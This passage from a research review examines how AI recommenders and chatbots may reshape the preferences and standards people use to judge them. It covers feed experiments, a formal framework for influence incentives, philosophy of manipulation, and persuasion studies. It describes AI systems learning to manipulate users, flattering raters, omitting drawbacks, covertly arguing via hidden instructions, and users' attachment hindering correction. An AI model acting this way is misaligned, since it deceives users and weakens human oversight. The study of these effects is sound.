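*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, the attachment is a safety problem because a model is harder to correct when its users defend it. OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance on the chatbot as one of GPT-5's improvements, but some users were asking for the earlier model back.

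But the attachment made these users more demanding towards OpenAI. They judged the product against an old version, so when the firm changed it, they complained more than people with looser expectations would have. Many of their posts also concerned how the company made its decisions, which people can object to without being attached to a chatbot. The complaints probably reflect some changed standards, along with older tastes, practical difficulties and ordinary consumer dissatisfaction.

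### What experiments on real feeds found

Field experiments offer stronger evidence, because researchers assign people to different feeds at random. Most measure political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics.

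Two later experiments studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in users' feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to either the platform's ranked feed or its chronological one.

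| Experiment | Participants | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months around the 2020 American election | No significant change in polarisation or other main attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months around the same election | No measurable change on eight measures |
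| Piccardi and colleagues | About 1,250 on X | Ten days in the 2024 campaign | Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 on X | Seven weeks in 2023 | Turning ranking on moved some opinions to the right, by about five percentage points on policy priorities; party loyalty did not change |

The Meta experiments were large enough that they are unlikely to have missed a big effect over three months. However, most participants had used ranked feeds for years before the researchers changed them. If ranking had already altered someone's views, a few months without it might not reverse the change. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison feed differed somewhat from the usual one.

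Gauthier's experiment gives a reason to take the first objection seriously. Switching people to the ranked feed changed their opinions, but switching them off it had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. A null result from switching an algorithm off is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm had no effect when people first started using it.

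The four experiments tested whether changing the feed changes people's attitudes. This is one step in the process by which a recommender could learn to change people because doing so raises its score, but none of the experiments tested whether a recommender learns this. The effects on X make the step credible, though they are modest and come from one platform and one country. Most of the attitudes concerned politics in general, so changing them would change the standard for the platform only if people then used those attitudes to judge or regulate it.

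Changing a feed affects clicks and viewing time more readily than attitudes. People with chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their politics stayed the same. In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants clicked on partisan news less often but did not become measurably less polarised. The simulations mostly leave out this difference. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably and represent them all by the chance of a click. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" represent momentary behaviour, not what people want in the long run.

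Sharma and colleagues use "values" only for principles that guide a person across many situations. By that definition, someone who clicks more angry posts this month has not changed her values, and she may well wish she clicked fewer. But the effects of small choices can outlast the feed that prompted them. The chronological feed on X shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so for participants who had followed new activists while the ranking algorithm was on, the algorithm still influenced what they saw after it was turned off.

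## Which preferences should count after they have been changed

Suppose a woman in the experiment on X started following conservative activists because the ranked feed showed her their posts. She is now glad it did, but the prospect would have dismayed her a year earlier. The feed harmed her according to her old preferences and benefited her according to her new ones. Anyone who wants an AI system to serve her must decide which preferences to use. A public faces the same choice between its old and new standards when it asks whether AI has improved them.

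### A decision process in which people can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. In state s the agent takes an action a, reaches a new state s′ and collects a reward R(s, a, s′). Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

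That description assumes that the reward function never changes. In the new version, the rewards are a person's ratings, which depend on her cognitive state θ. This covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates what the AI does. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s, so the process has a probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

of reaching both a new state of the world and a new state of mind. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that the person gives to a step when her state of mind is θ. She can also rate steps that happen while she is in some other state of mind, just as a sober man can say how his friends should treat him when he is drunk.

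A process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest total rating under every θ that the person could reach. If such a policy exists, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which θ's ratings should count.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the natural baseline, here the course that θ would have taken if the AI had done nothing. A policy influences her if

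P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | policy) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction),

where H is the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences her. This definition is broader than the one based on causal diagrams, because it includes side effects. If the best-scoring behaviour happens to change her, the incentive exists even when the change itself earns nothing.

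It isn't always clear what "doing nothing" would mean. Social media researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological feeds, random suggestions, other recommenders and no platform at all, and each comparison implies a different amount of influence. The natural course isn't necessarily good either, since a man's friends may be drawing him into gambling without AI being involved.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

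In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he keeps his original views or returns to them. The original Bob rates inaction at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. The converted Bob rates inaction at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100.

Suppose the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. The first step of influence scores −100, because the original Bob rates it, and each later step scores 100, because the converted Bob rates it. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction scores 20. Over three, influence scores 100 and inaction scores 30, so converting Bob is the best policy when the horizon is three steps or longer. The three-step totals depend on which Bob does the rating.

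| Whose ratings count | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it keeps showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's | 30 | −300 |
| The converted Bob's | −300 | 300 |
| Bob's as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

Bob's being so pleased after conversion, as the last row shows, justifies converting him only if 100 points from the converted Bob mean as much as 100 from the original. If ratings decide the outcome, each Bob also has a reason to exaggerate. The original could rate conspiracy theories at −1,000 to protect himself, the converted Bob could answer with 10,000, and the exaggeration would never end.

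Adding up ratings in this way can even favor something that a person opposes in every state of mind. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and after the influence she rates them 25 and 20. She always prefers inaction by five points. Over two steps, though, inaction earns a total of 10, while one step of influence followed by one of inaction earns 25. If the ratings measured happiness, changing her might be a kindness, like treating depression. But if she has only started giving higher ratings, the change raises the AI's score without benefiting her.

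### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which settles whose ratings count in a different way.

| Objective | What it maximises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ratings of each step by the person as she is at that step | It favours turning her into someone who gives higher ratings |
| Final | Ratings of every step by the person as she is at the end | Her earlier views count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over a single step, by 100 to 10 |
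| Initial | Ratings of every step by the person as she was at the start | It can lock in her first preferences, or satisfy them in a way that makes her miserable |
| Natural-shift | Ratings of each step by the person as she would have been by then without the AI | It gives up on helping her do better than her natural course, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time ratings, but only among policies that leave her on her natural course | Often only inaction qualifies, which rules out much teaching and therapy |
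| Myopic | The present person's rating of the next step alone | The AI plans badly and still favours quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Ratings by one chosen version of her, perhaps an ideally informed one | Someone must choose the version, and fulfilling its wishes can turn her into a different one |
| ParetoUD | Gains by some versions' ratings, provided that no version she could become rates the policy below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

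The initial objective can lead an AI to manipulate people, even though changing their ratings cannot raise a score that uses only their first ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, since each time he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

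Optimizing the same objective can also change people without locking anything in. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. By his initial ratings, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he then rates every step at −10. The same policy is best under the natural-shift objective, since without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

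Several of these objectives resemble the way firms train AI now. Recommenders that learn from long-term engagement roughly follow the real-time objective. Chatbot training that uses people's ratings of finished answers resembles the final objective, if each word of the answer counts as a step. The model can then get a higher rating by winning the reader over before the end, for instance by flattering her or leaving things out. If the whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks myopic. Carroll and colleagues present these as loose matches that depend on simplifying assumptions.

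ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows some influence. Taylor cannot choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whichever she became, she would then prefer that career to the other, but her present self and both possible future selves think that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. It is not allowed to influence Bob, because the original Bob objects to any influence.

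*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a response to this work, objects that such caution makes alignment trivial unless people also say how to evaluate a change in preferences. The objection is fair. The rule also, oddly, gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could produce, including those that only brainwashing would produce. The more thoroughly an AI could manipulate someone, the fewer things it may do for her, even if it would never use that ability.

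### The same numbers, a different verdict

Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge would energise her, and she would then rate being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for evenings when she is tired.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the numbers must lead to the same advice for both. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. Others would leave Diana alone too, because she has asked for that and it is her evening.

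One reply is that a better model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues doubt that engineers could capture everything relevant for an assistant that handles all sorts of people and requests. Their argument shows that ratings and probabilities are not enough to determine the right answer about Diana, though there may still be one.

Treating Diana's mood as part of the state of the world and using a single reward function throughout doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that one can always rewrite the problem this way once one has chosen an objective, but doing so doesn't help anyone choose the objective.

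### Shorter and longer horizons

Bob's case suggests an easy remedy, which is to shorten the AI's horizon. If the AI counts only one or two steps, converting him does not increase total reward under the real-time objective. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out.

A longer horizon can make influence worthwhile when a shorter one would not. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which nothing happens by chance, the person has two possible reward functions, and the AI's change to her cannot be reversed. If her long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then beyond some horizon every best real-time policy changes her. Any reward lost in changing her, however large, is spread over so many steps that it hardly affects the average.

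But a short horizon can also create an incentive, because it leaves out later harm. Clickbait gets the next click but disappoints the reader, who then thinks less of everything the service suggests. A program that counts only the next click keeps choosing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Yet a longer horizon can also introduce a different kind of influence, because the program might learn to make viewers addicted, which takes many steps and produces results slowly.

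A program may plan further ahead than its designers intend. Krueger's experiments showed this in programs that competed to be copied, and ordinary retraining can have the same effect. Suppose a service picks each video by predicting how long the whole viewing session will last, as YouTube did in 2016. That length depends on what the service shows later in the session, so each time engineers retrain the model, it learns which video to show now given what the latest version will show afterwards. Repeating this amounts to a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. If the predictions are accurate and viewers' behaviour follows stable rules, the service ends up choosing roughly the same videos as a program trained for long-term engagement, although it only chooses one video at a time.

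### Present aims and future selves

Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because everyone judges from a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues connect their initial objective with Parfit's present-aim theory, under which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to their future ones.

This theory has a good deal in its favour, since people can only make decisions using their present aims, and following those aims would have protected the original Bob. It does less well for Derek, who becomes a poet and regrets it, although an assistant that kept up with his changing aims would at least stop encouraging him once he regretted it. Keeping up with changes doesn't help Bob after someone has converted him, because his present aims are then those of a conspiracy theorist. The theory therefore gives anyone who can reach Bob a strong reason to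 change his mind before the assistant asks what he wants.

Parfit also discussed a self-interest theory, under which people should do what is best for them in the long run, whatever they want today. That theory would rule out Derek's unhappy career, but applying it requires an account of what is best, and Derek's two selves disagree about that.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise, a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. In Bob's case, over three steps, inaction scores higher than influence only if the converted Bob's ratings get less than about 35 per cent of the weight. Someone still has to set the weights, and the two Bobs would set them differently. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who revised the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

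They also recount a debate about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off by their own judgement afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can change the values behind that judgement, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Requiring both would protect Bob, but it would also forbid much good teaching, since pupils often resent practice that they are later glad they did.

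### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, made this the model of an adaptive preference, which people form by fitting their wishes to what they can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he meant an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

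Elster criticized the utilitarian view that a society should satisfy people's wants. On that view, if the fox does not want the grapes, he loses nothing when others keep them from him. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to keep them from him. He would have been better off with the grapes. And if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. Similarly, if a control loop has no anchor, its reference value can adapt to any outcome, so a match between the two cannot show which outcome is better.

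Of the philosophical arguments, this one is the most persuasive in cases where a technology's makers control what people can get. If patients accept how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers only because they think no chatbot could do better, their acceptance does not justify that rate.

People fit their wishes to their circumstances all the time, often sensibly. A woman who gets over a hopeless infatuation has adapted to what she can have, and so has a runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing. So adapting to a limit does not by itself discredit a preference.

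One could lower the branch and see whether the fox eats the grapes. If he does, he was only resigned. If he still refuses, the test is inconclusive, because he may have found something he likes better or may have permanently talked himself out of liking grapes.

### What people want to want

Many people click on angry posts and wish they didn't. They have a first-order desire to click and a second-order desire (a desire about their desires) to stop. Harry Frankfurt based an influential account of free action on this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it, a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. This gives a practical answer for AI in common cases. A recommender could serve the reader's wish to stop instead of her urge to click.

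The economist David George, whom Carroll and colleagues discuss, thought that second-order preferences could settle whether a change in tastes had been good for someone, as long as those preferences had not changed too. This seems right for much everyday influence. A feed that makes someone click more may not change her opinion of clicking, and that opinion can then be used to judge the change.

Frankfurt's approach fails when the influence changes both first-order and second-order preferences. A man who spends a year with a chatbot that agrees with everything he writes may come to enjoy agreement and to believe that wanting honest criticism is a sign of low self-esteem. His second-order preference now approves of the first-order one, but both came from the chatbot. Checking the second-order preference against a third-order one raises the same question about the third, and so on without end.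 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this regress as one of the main objections to the approach.

Some philosophers therefore require better reflection. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that this fails too, because tests that require only a little reflection count some people as autonomous who clearly are not, while stricter tests exclude people who clearly are.

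### How the preference came about

*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) uses "psychological twins" to explain why many philosophers consider how a person acquired her values. The twins have exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. No examination of their present minds can tell them apart, but most people feel that only one of them has values of her own. Frankfurt appears to have accepted that the twins are equally free, which is consistent but hard to believe.

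*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes a historical test that John Christman proposed in 1991. Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold. First, she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection caused this lack of resistance. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

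The test gives the right result for the brainwashed twin, who would have resisted, and for a music teacher's pupils who knew what she was trying to teach them and went along with it. It works less well for slow changes. A viewer may notice every small shift in her taste and mind none of them, because each new suggestion is only slightly more violent than the last, which she has already got used to. Each step passes the test partly because of the steps before it, but she would have resisted if someone had shown her at the start where she would end up.

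Christman later replaced the test with a hypothetical one, which asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. Weimer objects that she would reflect with the mind she has now. If the brainwashers made their values central to her identity, she would use those values to judge the brainwashing, and might well be grateful for it, but only because it had given her those values.

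An acceptable history is not enough, either. Mele imagines an addiction specialist, Alice, who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin to study the experience from within. She succeeds, later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, and finds that she cannot stop. Nobody manipulated her, and she chose the process knowingly, but she no longer governs her desire. Mele suggests the further condition that she must be able to get rid of a desire if she rationally judges that she should.

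A historical test can also be too strict. Some people hated and resisted the piano lessons their parents forced on them but now love playing. It would be strange to tell them that their love of music is not their own.

### From one person to a public

The conflict between old and new preferences is harder to resolve when the people concerned also disagree with one another. Suppose five people decide by majority how many dangerous answers medical chatbots may give per 10,000 conversations. Their limits are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, so they settle on the middle figure, 2. After some years of using chatbots, the second person's limit has risen to 3 and the third person's to 4, and the group settles on 4.

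If a court held the group to the old limit, it would overrule the current majority in favour of opinions that two members no longer hold. If it accepted the new limit, it would let the chatbots' influence on those two decide the matter for all five. Asking those two to reflect on how their views arose might help, but the first person would have a complaint whatever they replied, because other people's changes of mind moved the limit further from her figure while her own view stayed the same.

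A group's standard can also change without any member changing theirs. Suppose the two strictest members die, and two young people who grew up with chatbots and would accept 4 and 5 take their places. The figures are now 2, 4, 4, 5 and 6, so the limit again rises to 4. The newcomers have no earlier opinions to compare with their present ones. One would have to imagine how they would have grown up without chatbots to establish how chatbots affected their standards.

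Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could cover such cases if θ stood for the combined preferences of a group. That would describe the change from 2 to 4, but a single θ wouldn't show whether people had changed their minds or the membership had changed. ParetoUD would be stricter still for a group if it gave a veto to every possible future version of each member, and with millions of people, hardly any policy would be allowed.

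*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge an AI's fairness by how well it satisfies each party over a whole course of events instead of one output at a time. Groups that disagree could then take turns getting their way, which improves on a rule that always favours the majority. But each party's satisfaction depends on what it has come to expect. A party that has learned to expect little would be easy to satisfy, so the record would look fair even if that party got little.

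### Acceptable and unacceptable ways to change people

None of these tests works in every case, but people agree about many cases. Hardly anyone objects when an adviser helps Taylor out of her indecision, or when a news service changes a reader's mind by reporting something true and important. The simulated chatbot that learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking would have few defenders. Carroll and colleagues draw some hope from this, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of what helping means.

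These cases differ mostly in how the change happened. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, but they do not agree on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts under three headings: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. One well-known account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers the simulated recommender that hardened users' political views, but not nagging and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice.

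Alan Strudler's condition is narrower and easier to apply. He counts an influence as manipulation if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works, though he recognizes other kinds of manipulation too. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that soothes a woman's worries about her health because this pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. If the assistant told her each time that this was why it was soothing her, the soothing would probably stop working. A doctor who explains why a worry is groundless can also tell the patient why she is saying so without making the explanation less effective.

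Accuracy alone is not enough, because a speaker can manipulate with true statements by deliberately leaving out what the listener would consider relevant. A firm also can't excuse itself by pointing out that its product is bound to influence people somehow, since a feed must put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

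Mele's example of Alice also shows why people should be able to reverse changes to their preferences. A change that someone can examine and undo is easier to recognize as a mistake and does less damage if it is one. Consent beforehand also matters, though Alice consented and still ended up trapped.

These features also separate cases that have the same numbers. Few people would object to the trainer's nudges if Diana set it up herself, knowing that she would resent it on tired evenings, and could switch it off when she liked. Many would object if her employer installed it to cut insurance costs and she could not switch it off, even if she enjoyed the exercise. If the AI had changed Bob's mind by showing him genuine documents about a real cover-up, along with the best case against believing in it, he would have learned something, even though his ratings before and after could be the same as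 in the original example.

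## How far AI moves public opinion, including opinion about AI

A chatbot that argues for a policy can change many people's opinion of that policy in under ten minutes. Chatbots change political views far less when people use them for their own purposes, because politics seldom comes up and a passing remark persuades few people. Most of the evidence concerns policies and candidates. Only a few experiments test whether AI changes people's opinions of AI, which is how it could change the standards they use to govern it.

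### Persuasion in paid conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers paid 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

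GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive when people talked with it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average.

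The most effective of eight instructions was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second program to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade best, and the model then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one of the GPT-4o versions. An organisation can therefore persuade people without one of the most advanced models, though it still needs them to talk to the model it has.

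Persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate.

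The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. Still, someone who changes her mind after hearing 22 claims, six or seven of them false, has been partly informed and partly misled, and she can hardly check them all in nine minutes.

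Chatbots changed voters' opinions of candidates less in the United States than in Canada and Poland, in experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. A few months before the 2024 presidential election, according to Brewminate, researchers asked about 2,300 Americans to rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explain their preference. Each participant then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that had read the explanation and argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Americans had probably heard so much about both candidates that a chatbot could add little.

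### From opinions to actions

People can give a higher rating without acting on it, so *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. The 14,779 British participants talked with a model about one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, or about a neutral subject. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second.

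How much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes did not reliably predict how many signatures it produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither was reliably different from zero. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine all the techniques. The studies could have missed a modest correlation because they compared few versions and the effects on signing varied little.

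Further analysis suggests that the two effects diverged because attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In a control loop, getting more signatures from existing supporters changes how hard people push but leaves what they want mostly unchanged. A chatbot could therefore strengthen or weaken public pressure on AI firms without changing anyone's view of how AI should behave.

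### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot on people who chose their own subjects. They built a service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

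In one group, of 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The instructions told it to argue in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

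The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The final row comes from an unplanned analysis of people whose recent conversations had touched on a suitable subject. The researchers did not choose these people at random.

| Persuasion | Whose opinions | Movement towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | Everyone assigned to it, straight afterwards | 0.36 |
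| Eight weeks of covert argument | Everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | Those who heard an argument because of their assignment | 0.068 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | Those who heard an argument and had an opening for one in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |

On a five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by about half a point and the eight-week covert campaign by a twentieth of a point. In an imaginary referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about one. The uncertainty range for the covert effect extends to zero, so the true effect could be even smaller.

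### Why so little got through

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income, although it should have been an easy subject to raise because it bears on jobs, taxes and household money. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about money. This raised the share to only 60 per cent by the end, even though the researchers were paying people for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

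Other political subjects came up even less often, with abortion in 0.04 per cent of conversations on the service and immigration in 0.3 per cent. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures showing that about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Only 13 per cent of Americans use chatbots for news, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web (2026).

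But limited reach explains only part of the weak result. Assignment to the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If these people had moved as far as those who had the open conversation, the group's average would have shifted by about 0.18, but it shifted by only about a fifth of that.

The covert arguments were short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, since participants in the open conversation gave their opinions as soon as it ended. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14 after a month, which is four times the covert effect instead of ten. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many of these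 short arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

A firm that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and users might notice. Even in this restrained version, the covert group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

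AI can also reach people who never choose to discuss a subject with it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that the short AI answers shown with search results influenced what people thought about health subjects such as raw milk and fluoride in drinking water. Users raise the subject themselves when they search for it, so the summaries don't have to wait for an opening as the covert chatbot did.

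### Years, many subjects and the young

The experiment by Velez and colleagues lasted eight weeks. Fisher, who studied politically biased chatbots, asks in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* what happens "when people interact with them for years". That depends heavily on how fast each effect fades, and a side experiment on the same service gives some indication.

In July 2026, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 users to discuss social media with the chatbot and randomly assigned each user to one of two versions. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. Users of the first version ended up 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than users of the second. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101. About nine weeks after the researchers withdrew the chatbot's instructions, it was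 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero.

The long-term effect of covert argument depends heavily on how quickly it fades. By a rough calculation, if every eight weeks added 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, five years would add about 1.1, three times the effect of the open conversation. If only a sixth of the effect survived each eight-week period, roughly as in the social media experiment, the total would level off at about 0.04, however long the campaign lasted. The weekly surveys during the main experiment showed no sign of a growing effect, which fits the second case better. Neither calculation accounts for people who act on a new opinion, by joining a group or choosing a career, and then keep it for other reasons.

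The experiment also did not test a chatbot with a slight bias on many subjects at once. Basic income came up in about 3 per cent of the covert group's conversations, but a general tendency to trust markets, or to treat new technology as progress, could affect answers about schools, medicine and work. Such a tendency would reach almost every user. Velez and colleagues point out that outside observers would also have more chances to detect it. That is true if someone is trying to hide a change from the chatbot's usual answers, but a tendency that has been there from the start is harder to detect.

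The participants were registered voters with an average age of 47, and most had formed their political opinions over decades of experience and conversation. The experiments did not include any children. A 12-year-old who asks a chatbot what a trade union is may have no earlier view for it to change, so measuring the chatbot's influence would require comparing her with children who learned about unions in some other way.

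Other features of the study could have inflated or reduced the effect. The researchers chose a subject that few Americans have firm views on, so they expect opinions to move less on more divisive subjects. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and the British experiments found that training a model to persuade can make it more effective. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

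### Opinions about chatbots, formed by talking to chatbots

The side experiment on social media is a useful comparison for AI because it also concerned a technology that people were thinking of restricting. The chatbot's arguments weakened the beliefs that heavy use harms young people and that scientists agree it does. But support for banning under-16s from social media changed by only an estimated 0.045 standard deviations in the week of the conversations, which could easily be chance. People can change their minds about a technology's harms without changing their views on policy, at least for a while.

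In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six leading models about either a policy subject or travel. Six of the 12 policy subjects concerned chatbots. Participants gave their views on, for example, how human-like chatbots should be, whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with them, and whether a chatbot may draw on past conversations without telling the user. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

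About 44 per cent of those who discussed rules for chatbots said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers on a scale from 0 to 10 changed by an average of 1.3 points after the conversation. That average includes changes in both directions, and people's answers also vary at random, so public opinion as a whole moved less. Even so, chatbots helped change the standards people set for chatbots, and a firm or regulator might later use standards of this kind.

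The direction of the changes is mildly reassuring. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions tended to move the same way as in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so it probably came from discussing the policies rather than simply using a chatbot. For the questions about chatbots, the comparison came from a 2023 forum that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held under the name of Meta, which makes chatbots itself. People in the two settings may also have changed their minds for different reasons.

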